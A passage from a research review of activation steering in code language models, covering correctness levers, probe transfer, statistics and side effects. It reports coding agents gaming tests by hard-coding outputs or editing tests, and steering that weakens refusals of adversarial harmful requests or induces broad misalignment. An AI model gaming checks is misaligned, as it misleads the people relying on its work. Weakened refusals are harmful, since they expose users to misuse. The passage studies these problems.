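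Some combinations go against the hypothesis. Steering lowered DeepSeek's use of a safe salt, a random value mixed into a password before hashing, from 68.8% to 62.8% of the relevant programs. Random-number generators are a clearer exception. Without steering, all five models chose a secure generator over an ordinary one in 58% to 69% of their programs. Directions built only from pairs with that repair lowered the share in every model, and the shared direction raised it by only 2 to 5 points. So even when a model already produces the right solution and researchers have matched examples of it, the resulting direction may not help the model choose it.

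Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated! Understanding, Detecting, and Steering Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, report another weak result from steering a choice between two options. They took a Llama 3 model's solution to a programming task and told the model that a function in it was deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. The models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, usually kept the function. Across code and factual questions, steering the models toward either their own knowledge or the prompt improved success by at most 12.6% over a random baseline. The effect depended on the task, the model's size and the direction of steering. This is only a partial counterexample, because avoiding a familiar function can require an algorithm that the model doesn't have.

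Liu's experiment on medical questions is a stronger test of the hypothesis. Steering along fixed directions gave no reliable gain, even though repeated sampling showed that the model could produce many of the right answers. Those directions contrasted right answers with wrong ones across many questions, whereas Lu and colleagues kept the program the same and changed only the security choice. The hypothesis therefore also seems to require that the direction distinguish the right option from the one the model would otherwise choose.

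### Willingness to edit

Steering can also change whether a model tries to fix a program without changing how well it fixes it. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026), two models looked for bugs in a program, edited it and reviewed the edited version, for up to 100 rounds. The models saw only the current code, with no history or test results. The programs were correct and faulty C++ submissions to 20 competitive programming problems, and hidden tests checked every version.

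The models either rewrote the whole file or replaced one section at a time. The next table gives the repair and damage rates per round at temperature 0, before any steering. The repair rates come from runs that began with a faulty program, and the damage rates from runs that began with a correct one. The last column, calculated here from those rates, is the pass rate above which another round damages more programs than it repairs.

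| Model and type of edit | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one section | 2.3% | 29.3% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 10.1% | 16.5% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one section | 0.4% | 42.4% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | 1.9% | 9.9% | 16% |

The models often reported bugs in correct programs and damaged them while trying to fix them. In some runs, the model made a change, reversed it in the next round and then made it again.

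Wang-Lin and colleagues then looked for a "buggy code" direction in Qwen2.5-7B. They asked the model whether each program contained a bug, and kept the programs for which it gave "Y" or "N" a probability above 90%. The direction is the mean activation of the "Y" group minus that of the "N" group. By about layer 19 it separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC near 1, but this only shows that the direction predicts the model's answer, not whether the program actually has a bug.

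The direction represents more than a preference for the letter "Y". At layers 19 to 22, it was about as aligned with the difference between the "Y" and "N" outputs as a random direction would be. Steering at layer 22 also changed how many problems the model listed when the researchers asked it to count different kinds of issue.

In the repair loop that allowed one edit at a time, negative steering stopped all editing, so both correct and faulty programs stayed as they were. With positive steering, the model proposed more edits but often tried to replace lines that did not exist, which ended the loop. In a small demonstration, positive steering made the model report a bug in a working program that printed "Hello, World!", and negative steering made it accept a faulty version that printed "Hello, Word!".

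Qwen could already choose whether to edit a program, and steering changed that choice. But it fixed faulty programs in only 0.4% of rounds, and making it more willing to edit did not produce the missing repairs. Negative steering would raise the final pass rate compared with this harmful editing loop, but so would skipping the loop. To protect correct programs and still repair faulty ones, a developer would need a predictor of actual correctness to decide when to suppress editing.

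### Cheating on contradictory tests

A coding agent can pass tests without doing what the user asked, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs or changing the tests. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, tests whether steering can prevent this. It uses tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so a program can pass only by violating the specification. The researcher derived a "cheating direction" by contrasting activations and subtracted it at several layers, only while the model read the prompt or throughout the run.

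| Condition | Cheated | Solved legitimately |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 7.8% | 23.3% |
| Direction subtracted on the prompt only | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| Direction subtracted throughout | 1.0% | 13.5% |

With 103 tasks, these percentages correspond to about eight cases of cheating before steering, and four or one after it. Legitimate solutions fell from about 24 to 13 or 14. Steering therefore prevented four to seven cases of cheating, but it also led to about ten fewer legitimate solutions. If the model had switched from cheating to solving those tasks legitimately, the share of legitimate solutions would have risen.

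Steering the model away from cheating did not help it solve problems it couldn't already solve. The model also lost solutions it could already write, which the hypothesis does not predict. One possible reason is that cheating and honest problem-solving both depend on working out what the tests require, so the steering direction may also carry information needed for honest work.

The thesis also gives results for the tasks where the model was most inclined to cheat. With steering on the prompt alone, the model never cheated on these tasks and solved 31.3% legitimately. With steering throughout, it cheated on 6.3% and solved 50% legitimately. These percentages are consistent with only 16 tasks, so the difference in cheating could be a single case. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports a clearer advantage for steering on the prompt, which reduced cheating more and gave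 better accuracy than steering on the response. On the thesis's full set of tasks, steering throughout did slightly better than steering on the prompt alone on both measures, although it also includes the prompt.

### Evidence from whole programs

To test the hypothesis directly on ordinary bugs, a researcher could sample each failing task many times without steering, group the tasks by how often the model succeeds, and compare how often steering fixes the tasks in each group. This would help interpret the experiment by Tahimic and Cheng, who describe some of their repairs as bug fixes and new algorithms. The unsteered model may well write a simple counting loop like the one in `char_frequency` in other attempts, so such repairs don't necessarily show that steering supplied missing solutions.

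| Type of error | What steering changed | Did correctness rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong type after edits to names or annotations | Restored the right type in 50–60% of failed TypeScript tasks | Yes, on tasks the model had failed; damage to correct predictions unknown |
| Vague but acceptable type | Much less than for outright type errors | Only slightly |
| Unsafe cryptographic call | 5 to 15 points more secure programs | Secure and valid programs rose by 2 to 10 points, without functional tests |
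| Needless edits to a correct program | Stopped the edits | It stayed correct |
| Real bug in a repair loop | Stopped the edits, or led to more edits that often could not apply | No repairs when editing stopped; no clear benefit from more edits |
| Cheating on contradictory tests | Cut cheating from 7.8% to 3.8% or 1.0% | No, legitimate solutions fell by about ten points |

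## Whether a lever found on one set of tasks works on others

In most steering experiments so far, the test tasks closely resembled the tasks used to find the direction. Developers would want a lever that also works on unfamiliar problems, in other programming languages and in large code bases. Researchers have rarely tested levers in these settings, but they have tested predictors. Those tests are relevant because gated steering needs a predictor that still works on new tasks, and a direction that no longer separates passing from failing programs on those tasks is less likely to work for steering.

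### Predictors in a new language or benchmark

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges compared six predictors of code correctness on two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote up to ten programs per problem. The researchers then gave the model a second prompt containing the problem and one of its programs, and it answered in a single token whether the program was correct. They did this for each program and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the second prompt, using test results as labels. They compared the probe with the model's confidence, the probability it gave to "Yes", which requires no labelled examples.

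The researchers tested transfer between programming languages on 454 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest tasks, using Python, C++ and Java. They trained each predictor on one language and tested it on the other two. No problem appeared in both training and testing, even in different languages. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for whether a program passes its tests. LAT is a direction the researchers built from differences between passing and failing programs for the same problem.

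| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| LAT | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.760 | 0.666 |

On Qwen3-Coder, the probe's lead over confidence shrank from 0.119 to 0.035 and was no longer statistically significant. On gpt-oss, it shrank from 0.163 to almost nothing. LAT started lower on Qwen3-Coder but lost very little and stayed significantly ahead of confidence. On gpt-oss, however, LAT fell below confidence, so it isn't a dependable solution.

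A probe trained on one benchmark can predict failures on another less well than confidence, which needs no training data. A Qwen3-Coder probe trained on BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks that call software libraries, scored 0.697 on LiveCodeBench, where confidence scored 0.815. A probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.844 on that benchmark but 0.656 on BigCodeBench. Most of that drop is due to BigCodeBench being harder, since a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself reached only 0.688.

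AUROC measures only how well a predictor ranks programs. An alarm also needs a threshold, and the best threshold may change with the failure rate. In one of the test sets, 41.7% of Qwen3-Coder's Python programs passed, compared with 24.0% of its C++ programs. This difference would also change the effect of a lever. At Tahimic and Cheng's fix and break rates, steering would lower the pass rate by 3.8 percentage points in Python and 0.4 in C++.

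### Hard problems and faulty programs

The AUROC figures above compare passing and failing programs pooled across all problems. A pooled AUROC can be high even when the predictor cannot tell a passing program from a failing one for the same problem.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an easy problem, of which eight pass, and ten at a hard problem, of which two pass. A predictor gives every attempt at the easy problem the same high score and every attempt at the hard one the same low score. There are 100 ways to pair a passing program with a failing one. In 64 of them, the pass is from the easy problem and the failure from the hard one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In four, it is the other way round. In the remaining 32, both programs answer the same problem, and their tied scores count as half. The pooled AUROC is

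(64 + 16) / 100 = 0.80

The within-problem AUROC, which uses only pairs of programs for the same problem, is 0.5, or chance level. This predictor can be used to identify hard problems, but not to tell which programs for a given problem are more likely to fail.

Campos and colleagues found a similar pattern. When the language changed, within-problem AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.64 for every method and both models, while pooled AUROC was 0.67 to 0.81. The exception was gpt-oss in the language used for training, where the trained methods reached 0.69 to 0.78 within problems. Those methods detected something about the individual program but lost most of that ability in a new language.

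A probe that reads the model's state before it writes any code shows how much of the pooled score comes from the problem. On Qwen3-Coder, such a probe had a pooled score of 0.891 in the training language, slightly above the 0.886 of a probe that read the finished program on the same candidates. The first probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.514, close to chance, as one would expect when every attempt at a problem starts from the same prompt.

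A gate built on such a predictor would mostly determine which problems get steered. This could still help, because steering does less damage on problems the model seldom solves. But in the experiments on cryptographic code, steering also removed a smaller share of the failures when the model rarely chose the secure version. A gate that turns steering on for hard problems may therefore avoid most of the damage but miss the programs that steering is most likely to fix.

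### A signal in the prompt alone

Di Cicco's probe on Qwen3-4B also reads only the prompt, so the same question applies to it. Removing the linear effect of prompt length lowered its AUROC only from 0.88 to 0.84. To do this, Di Cicco fitted a straight line on the training tasks to predict each number in the hidden state from prompt length, then subtracted the predictions and retrained the probe.

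The subtraction removes only the linear effect of prompt length, so a nonlinear effect could remain. Di Cicco checked for one by giving prompt length to three more flexible models, including a random forest and a small neural network. None did better than logistic regression, which scored 0.657, so length in any form is too weak a predictor to explain the probe's result.

Di Cicco repeated the procedure on 50 random splits of the 444 tasks and chose the layer using only the training part of each. The reported 95% interval of ±0.008 is too narrow as a guide to other tasks, because the 50 splits reuse the same problems. With 178 passes and 266 failures, the standard formula for the sampling error of an AUROC gives about ±0.035.

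Difficulty remains a possible explanation. Di Cicco could have tested it by subtracting the effect of LiveCodeBench's easy, medium and hard labels, in the same way as length. The test tasks also came from the same benchmark as the training tasks. When the programming language changed, the score of the comparable prompt-only probe on Qwen3-Coder fell from 0.891 to 0.755, about the same as the score of the model's confidence.

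### Control over a verdict

A predictor might transfer better if it uses a part of the hidden state that causes the model's behaviour. Campos and colleagues tested this on a second target, whether the model's "Yes" or "No" answer about a program was right. They looked for a small part of the hidden state that determines the answer.

Their method runs the model on two programs, a base and a source, and copies part of the source's state h(s) into the base's state h(b):

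h' = h(b) + RRᵀ(h(s) − h(b))

The matrix R selects six directions, and training adjusts R until the model gives the source's verdict on the base program. The share of new swaps that produce the intended verdict measures how much control those directions have. The researchers then trained a probe on the six values alone.

On Qwen3-Coder, the six-value probe predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUROC of 0.728 when the language changed, compared with 0.668 for a probe on the whole state and 0.643 for confidence. Probes on six random directions scored 0.48 to 0.61, so the gain did not come from using fewer values.

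On gpt-oss, successful control did not guarantee good prediction. In several later layers, the swaps succeeded 91% to 95% of the time, but the six-value probe scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language, no better than random directions. In two earlier layers, the swaps succeeded only 54% to 64% of the time, but the probe scored higher, at 0.56 to 0.68.

The swap test explains how this can happen. It shows that the six directions determine which answer the model gives, whether that answer is right or wrong. The training examples included only programs that the model had judged correctly, so the model answered yes exactly when the program worked. These examples therefore could not be used to distinguish the model's answer from the correct one. Outside the training examples, the two often differ, because gpt-oss was only moderately better than guessing at judging its own code. Its later layers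 may contain a settled verdict and little of the uncertainty that would indicate a mistake.

Even on Qwen3-Coder, the six-value probe had no advantage in predicting program correctness, scoring slightly below the best predictor that did not use interventions. Its advantage in predicting verdicts also held only when training and testing used the same benchmark. For Qwen3-Coder, every verdict predictor trained on LiveCodeBench scored below 0.5 when tested on BigCodeBench.

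Steering with a direction that flips the model's verdict changes which programs the model accepts, but doesn't change the programs themselves. Wang-Lin and colleagues' "buggy code" direction had a similar limit, since it changed whether the model tried to edit a program but didn't make the edits work.

### Choices that alter the direction

To find a correctness direction, researchers must choose the training data, the prompt, the token position and the formula. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues tested 576 combinations of these choices across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The test was to pick the one correct program among four candidates for a task. Guessing is right 25% of the time, and recognising that a task is hard doesn't help, because all four programs are for the same task.

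| Source of the training examples | Accuracy on BigCodeBench | Accuracy on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark | 52% | 50% |
| MBPP+ | 35% | 43% |
| Tasks written by a language model | 22% | 42% |

These figures are averages over the other choices. On BigCodeBench, the source of the examples accounted for 75% of the variation in accuracy, and with an unsuitable source the direction did no better than guessing. On HumanEval, the source accounted for only 18%, and the model and the method used to build the direction mattered more.

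The best token position also depended on the benchmark. With a difference of means and a plain prompt, averaging the state over the whole program gave 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, compared with 48% to 54% for the last token alone. On HumanEval, the last token did better, with 65% to 75% compared with 50% to 64% for the average. The difference of means was the only choice that did well on both benchmarks. It generally beat principal component analysis, which keeps the direction of greatest variation among the pairs.

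Ribeiro and colleagues then tried to get a cleaner direction by removing irrelevant differences between passing and failing programs. They introduced one small fault into each of a set of correct solutions, such as changing `==` to `!=`, and kept only the versions that failed the tests. On BigCodeBench, the resulting direction distinguished new pairs of this kind with 83.3% accuracy. But when used to choose among four candidates, it scored 19.6%, while a direction fitted to ordinary failed attempts scored 56.7%. Even at the layer that worked best in hindsight, it reached only 36.8%. On HumanEval, the drop was much smaller, from 52.8% to 47.6%.

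They attribute the BigCodeBench result to the fact that a planted fault leaves the rest of a correct solution in place, whereas a model's own failure may use a different structure or algorithm. This limits what one can infer from Miglani and colleagues' success at detecting small mutations. It also suggests that a direction built from neatly matched pairs should be tested on the model's natural errors before anyone relies on it. The study did not steer with any of these directions, so it does not show whether the planted-fault direction would be less effective for steering.

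### What a test of transfer has to include

The direct evidence on levers covers only a few kinds of change. Cho and colleagues' features helped on several multiple-choice tests, Lucchetti and Guha's type directions transferred between Python and TypeScript, and Lu and colleagues' direction helped with security weaknesses absent from the data used to find it. None of these experiments shows that a lever for ordinary program failures transfers.

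To show that a lever works on new tasks, a researcher would have to fix the direction, layer, strength and any gate threshold before running the final test. *The Confidence Manifold* finds its direction on one set of questions and tests it on another. For code, one could choose all the settings using LiveCodeBench and then run BigCodeBench once.

Tahimic and Cheng tested whether a lever itself transfers between models by moving the same feature, at the same strength, from the base version of Gemma to the instruction-tuned one. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao tested whether their procedure transfers by repeating all of it on Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, with 800 new pairs of programs for each weakness. A user of a third model would have to collect new pairs again. On Qwen, the joint score rose for all five weaknesses, by an average of about 12 points,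 compared with 25.5 on Llama. The best settings also changed. For path traversal, they were 32 heads with strengths of 5 and 3 on Llama, but 16 heads with strengths of 1 and 1 on Qwen.

Yan and Yao tested one important kind of transfer by taking the pairs that supplied the directions from four collections of coding tasks and the test questions from a fifth. All five collections were in Python, and the test questions were isolated functions. Yan and Yao acknowledge that they did not test prompts from real repositories, which may also contain other files and earlier edits.

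They also suggest why some directions carried over to new questions better than others. The deserialization pairs usually had the same repair, which replaced a dangerous loading function with a safe one. The path traversal pairs had no clear common repair in 55% of cases, and steering reduced that weakness much less. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on five weaknesses, and code injection did not fit it well. The code injection pairs also mostly replaced one function with another, though the functions varied more.

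A test must also compare the lever with several random directions of the same length, applied at the same layer with the same gate. It should also compare the lever with ordinary alternatives on a similar budget: a better prompt, a second sample and fine-tuning on the same labelled examples. Yan and Yao also combined steering with their prompt of security hints. For unsafe deserialization, the joint score rose from 13.8 with hints alone to 52.6 with both, but steering alone scored 94.1. The combination beat steering alone for only two weaknesses, path traversal and code injection.

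Finally, the tests must be strong enough to catch a program that only looks repaired. The tests in MBPP+ and HumanEval+ are meant to do this. Other forms of grading are easier to satisfy. *The Confidence Manifold* counts an answer as correct if it shares more words with the reference right answers than with the wrong ones, so steering could raise the score just by changing the wording. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* uses a language model to judge whether the output contains the intended language or library, which does not show that the code works.

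### How many tasks are enough

A researcher should run the same tasks with and without steering and report how many programs steering fixed and how many it broke. These counts determine how large the experiment has to be.

Suppose steering fixes 4% of all tasks and breaks 2%, for a net gain of two percentage points. For a model with a 50% pass rate, this corresponds to a fix rate of 8% and a break rate of 4%. Give each fixed task a score of +1, each broken task −1 and every other task 0. If F is the share fixed and B the share broken, the average score is F − B and its variance is F + B − (F − B)². The number of tasks needed is

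n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [F + B − (F − B)²] / (F − B)²

The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Here

n = 7.84 × 0.0596 / 0.0004 ≈ 1,170

In a typical experiment of this size, steering would fix 47 programs and break 23.

Most of the code experiments are smaller. By the same approximation, a gain of this size would reach significance about 18% of the time on HumanEval's 164 problems, 36% on Tahimic and Cheng's 388 test tasks, and 79% on BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks. In Miglani and colleagues' follow-up with 30 tasks, one would expect only about two outcomes to change, too few for any test to detect a difference.

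For the same net gain, the required sample size grows with the share of tasks whose outcomes change. If steering fixed 12% of tasks and broke 10%, the gain would still be two points, but detecting it would take about 4,300 tasks. Detecting a difference between pass rates of 50% and 52% on two separate sets of tasks would take about 9,800 tasks in each set.

Detecting a large effect takes far fewer tasks. If steering fixed 20% of tasks and broke 9%, about 180 tasks would be enough. *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* may have found an 11-point gain for its larger model, and a fair test would easily distinguish a gain that large from chance.

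Repeated attempts at one problem do not count as separate tasks. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, ten attempts at each of 100 problems provide about as much information as 182 independent tasks. The same applies to one problem translated into three languages. Campos and colleagues account for this by resampling whole problems with replacement 2,000 times and recalculating the difference between two methods each time. A problem drawn twice must count twice, but Miglani and colleagues' code merged such repeats, which made their confidence intervals faulty.

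### How the steering studies compare

The following table applies these requirements to five steering studies on code.

| Study | Settings fixed before the test | Change from the original setting | Random or unrelated directions | Other methods compared | Grading | Fixes and breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tahimic and Cheng | Yes | Same feature in the instruction-tuned model | One unrelated feature, in another layer | None | Three tests per task, all shown in the prompt | Both for the base model, fixes only for the tuned one |
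| *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* | Not stated in the abstract | Two model sizes, one benchmark | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract | MBPP+ | Net change only |
| Yan and Yao | Only in a separate check | New task collection; second model with new directions | Yes, but without figures | Prompting and fine-tuning | CodeQL and GPT-4.1, with a few unit tests for three weaknesses | Net rates |
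| Lucchetti and Guha | No, results shown for every layer | Python to TypeScript and back | Yes | Worked examples in the prompt | Match with the original type | Fixes only |
| Miglani and colleagues | Probe layer chosen on the reported scores | None for steering | Ten, matched in length | None | MBPP+ | Totals, with results for each task published separately |

None of these experiments tests a lever on tasks that require changes across a repository. Yan and Yao make the most thorough comparison with other methods, but with their small test sets they can reliably detect only large effects. Miglani and colleagues use the best random control and publish results for each task, so other researchers can count the fixes and breaks without rerunning the model.

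## What else changes when a feature is pushed or removed

Fix and break rates, like CorrSteer's side-effect ratio, cover only the tasks in a benchmark. A coding assistant also explains programs, follows instructions about libraries and style, works in several languages and refuses some requests. Steering could change any of these while the pass rate rises, so a developer also has to check for damage outside the benchmark.

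### Overlapping directions and shared features

Because of superposition, pushing the state along one direction also changes the readings along others. Suppose u = (1, 0) points toward passing programs, and the reading along w = (0.6, 0.8) measures how strongly the model leans toward writing Python. Both vectors have length one, so adding αu to the state changes the reading along w by α(u·w) = 0.6α. The table starts from the state x = (1, 2).

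| Change | New state | Reading along u | Reading along w |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | 1 | 2.2 |
| Add 3u | (4, 2) | 4 | 4.0 |
| Subtract 3u | (−2, 2) | −2 | 0.4 |
| Remove u | (0, 2) | 0 | 1.6 |

Amplifying the direction u shifts the model further toward Python, and subtracting it shifts the model away by the same amount, whatever the prompt. The effect of removing u during a run depends on the state, and a state with no activity along u doesn't change.

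Permanent removal from the weights goes further because no layer can write along u again. A layer that would otherwise write w at strength 1 now writes (0, 0.8), which gives a reading of only 0.64. This happens on every prompt, and the engineer can undo it only by restoring the weights. An added vector is easier to switch off, but its sign is also easy to flip. Yan and Yao note in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* that flipping the sign of their safety direction would in principle produce more vulnerable code.

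An engineer who knows about w can protect it by taking out the part of u that lies along it:

u − (u·w)w = (0.64, −0.48)

Pushing along this vector leaves the reading along w unchanged, but it moves the state less along u. At the same α, the state moves by 1.92 instead of 3, or by 2.4 if the vector is rescaled to length one. *OPIUM* (2026) uses this kind of correction, with rescaling, as a baseline for a more elaborate method.

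The correction protects only the directions the engineer thought of, and it doesn't help when two computations use the same feature. If a feature for indentation helps the model write both loops and explanations with code samples, changing it will affect both, however carefully the engineer separates it from other directions. Tahimic and Cheng's pass-steering feature may be such a case, since Gemma 2 wrote comments or nothing instead of functions after the feature was removed from its weights.

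### Strong pushes and later layers

A large push can also take the activations outside the range that the later layers normally receive. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate this kind of damage from the intended effect. They compare the probabilities of two matched answers, one with the wanted property (P₊) and one without it (P₋):

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

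Preference measures which of two answers the model favours, while utility measures how likely it is to give either of them instead of something else. For code, the answers could be a secure and an insecure version of one program. Suppose steering lowers the probability of the secure version from 0.30 to 0.20 and that of the insecure version from 0.20 to 0.05. Preference for the secure version rises from 0.41 to 1.39, but utility falls from 0 to −1.10.

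In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference at first changed in proportion to the steering strength and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions, so subtracting a feature reverses the preference but also reduces usable output. Xu and colleagues attribute this loss to activations moving away from their usual range. Curves derived from this assumption fit their measurements well, although that doesn't rule out other explanations.

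The danger of a push depends on its direction as well as its length, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) defines collateral damage as the expected unintended shift toward directions other than the target. In Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between this quantity and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) instead trains a separate model on ordinary activations and uses it to keep steered activations within the normal range.

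When a feature is pushed, later layers can amplify the change, weaken it or turn it into a different one. The model's output also becomes part of its input, so a small change in the opening words can alter an entire reply, and a changed import line can alter the rest of a program.

### Side effects among 67 behaviours

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering toward one behaviour changes many others. Its 67 behaviours include giving examples, refusing borderline requests, making the smallest possible code change and adding security defences without being asked. The paper built a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts.

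They then steered three models with each direction on 96 prompts, 16 of them about coding. They used five strengths and four samples at each, or about 128,000 replies per model. Another language model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each steered behaviour i and measured behaviour j, the researchers fitted a line to the scores and calculated

side effect = (average slope of score j against strength i) × (width of the range of strengths)

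If a score rises by 10 points per unit of strength and the strengths run from −0.02 to 0.02, the side effect is 0.4 points. The researchers used only strengths that kept the text coherent, so these are side effects of moderate steering. They counted a direction only if it changed the behaviour it targeted as intended, and they corrected the significance tests for the thousands of pairs.

| Result | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
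|---|---|---|---|
| Directions that worked | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of a significant effect, points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variation explained by cosine similarity | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Variation explained by the best similarity measure | 22% | 23% | 19% |

Steering along a typical direction changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. In a small control test, random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so an arbitrary disturbance does not explain the results. About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, in which the model either elaborated more or became terser. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B toward security defences raised its score for offering unrequested suggestions by 0.92 points, so a developer who wanted input checks might also get a list of proposed improvements.

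Cosine similarity, the u·w of the earlier example, explained little of these side effects. One reason is that side effects depend on which of the two directions is pushed, and cosine similarity doesn't. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18% to 26% of pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs, so no single similarity score can predict both. The overlap calculation is correct at the layer where the push enters, but it doesn't describe what later layers do with the push or how the model uses the second direction.

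Even the 23% figure is generous, because the researchers chose the best similarity measure for each model after seeing the results. They also tested a common safety check that treats a steering direction as harmless if it is not very similar to a refusal direction. Similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with the measured change in refusals.

Their own forecast uses only unsteered text. They fit a linear map W that predicts a later layer's activations from those at the steering layer, and a probe rⱼ for each behaviour at the later layer. The predicted effect of direction vᵢ on behaviour j is

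predicted effect = (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

Unlike cosine similarity, this method can predict different effects for i on j and j on i. For behaviours whose measured effects the researchers held out, its predicted rankings correlated with the measured ones at 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it gave the right sign 68% to 78% of the time, while always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. Cosine similarity was right 66% to 75% of the time on its own top tenth, which was not a statistically significant difference from the method's result.

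The forecast also predicts the size of effects poorly. The top tenth of its predictions contained only 18% to 23% of the largest measured effects. Ranking behaviours by how much they had changed under other directions found the largest effects more reliably, but it requires steering the model first. Ong and colleagues present the forecast as a way to decide what to audit, and at this accuracy it can't replace the audit. Their scores also depend on a language model's judgment of the text, so they don't measure whether code from the steered model still passed its tests.

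### Harmless aims and weaker refusals

The side effect with the most direct safety consequences is that models become less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three chat models for two harmless purposes: to refuse fewer innocent requests and to produce valid JSON, a structured data format. The steering worked, for instance raising the share of valid JSON from 61–69% to 69–81%. But the models also complied with more harmful requests, especially when the requests were designed to get around refusals.

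Xiong and colleagues attribute this mainly to the first few tokens. Steering toward helpful or structured openings makes the model less likely to open with a refusal, and the rest of the reply follows from the opening. Steering a code model to start writing a function sooner could have the same effect, although the experiment did not test this.

Ordinary safety checks can miss the side effects of steering. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three things that steering should preserve: general abilities, behaviour closely related to the target, and that related behaviour under unusual or adversarial prompts. When they steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests, the models mostly kept their general abilities and their refusals of plainly harmful requests, but their refusals under adversarial prompts became much weaker. In a second experiment, steering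 models to rely more on supplied documents also made them easier to mislead with irrelevant text. This matters for coding agents because they read a lot of text the user did not write.

Steering a model with a direction derived from code can also change its answers on other subjects. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on insecure programs and used the average change in its activations as a steering direction. Adding this direction to the original model produced harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. This direction isn't one that would be used to reduce bugs, but the result shows why tests of directions meant to improve code should include requests that don't involve code.

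### Retraining the layer that receives the push

In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce side effects by changing the part of the model that receives the push. Their method, Supervised Transcoder Replacement, replaces one layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) with a transcoder and keeps the rest of the model fixed. The MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but learns to reproduce the MLP's output instead of its input.

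They train the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector, using the sum of three losses:

loss = target loss with steering on + protection loss with steering on + fidelity loss with steering off

The first term rewards the wanted behaviour. The second penalises differences from the original model on prompts where the temporary vector is active but should not change behaviour. The third keeps the unsteered model close to the original. After training, the researchers freeze the transcoder, discard the temporary vector and fit an ordinary steering direction to the transcoder's features.

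In the tests, the target was a preference for accepting correction, and the protected behaviour was refusing harmful requests. The table gives results for a steering vector trained only on the target. Harmful compliance is the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with, on datasets not used in training. The target score is the average probability of the preferred answer, as a percentage.

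| Model | Measure | No steering | Ordinary steering | Steering with STR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Harmful compliance | 11.44 | 42.46 | 14.42 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Target score | 77.11 | 79.74 | 79.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful compliance | 17.16 | 20.37 | 15.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Target score | 76.71 | 74.10 | 84.73 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Harmful compliance | 10.92 | 34.97 | 12.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Target score | 73.15 | 82.02 | 84.13 |

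On Gemma-3-4B, ordinary steering raised the target score by less than three points and nearly quadrupled harmful compliance. STR removed about 90% of that increase in harmful compliance while barely lowering the target score. With a difference-of-means direction, STR scored 0.9 points lower than ordinary steering on the target on Llama. The drop on Gemma-3-4B was smaller and could be due to chance.

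The method requires training a large new component for each model, with examples of both the target behaviour and the behaviour to protect. This component replaces the original MLP, so it changes the model even when steering is off. On Gemma-3-12B, the replacement alone raised the target score from 73.15 to 78.19, nearly half of the total gain with STR. An engineer who wants the original model back must restore the original MLP as well as stop steering.

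*OPIUM* is a lighter alternative that doesn't change the model's weights and optimises one vector for both the target and protection. In tests by Yu, Liu and colleagues, it kept harmful compliance on Llama at 17.41%, close to the unsteered level, but compliance on Gemma-3-4B still reached 38.85%. These tests covered only the preference for correction and refusals. To steer a code model, an engineer would have to supply protection examples for every ability that matters, and STR might not protect an ability without examples.

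### How a correctness push could change the language

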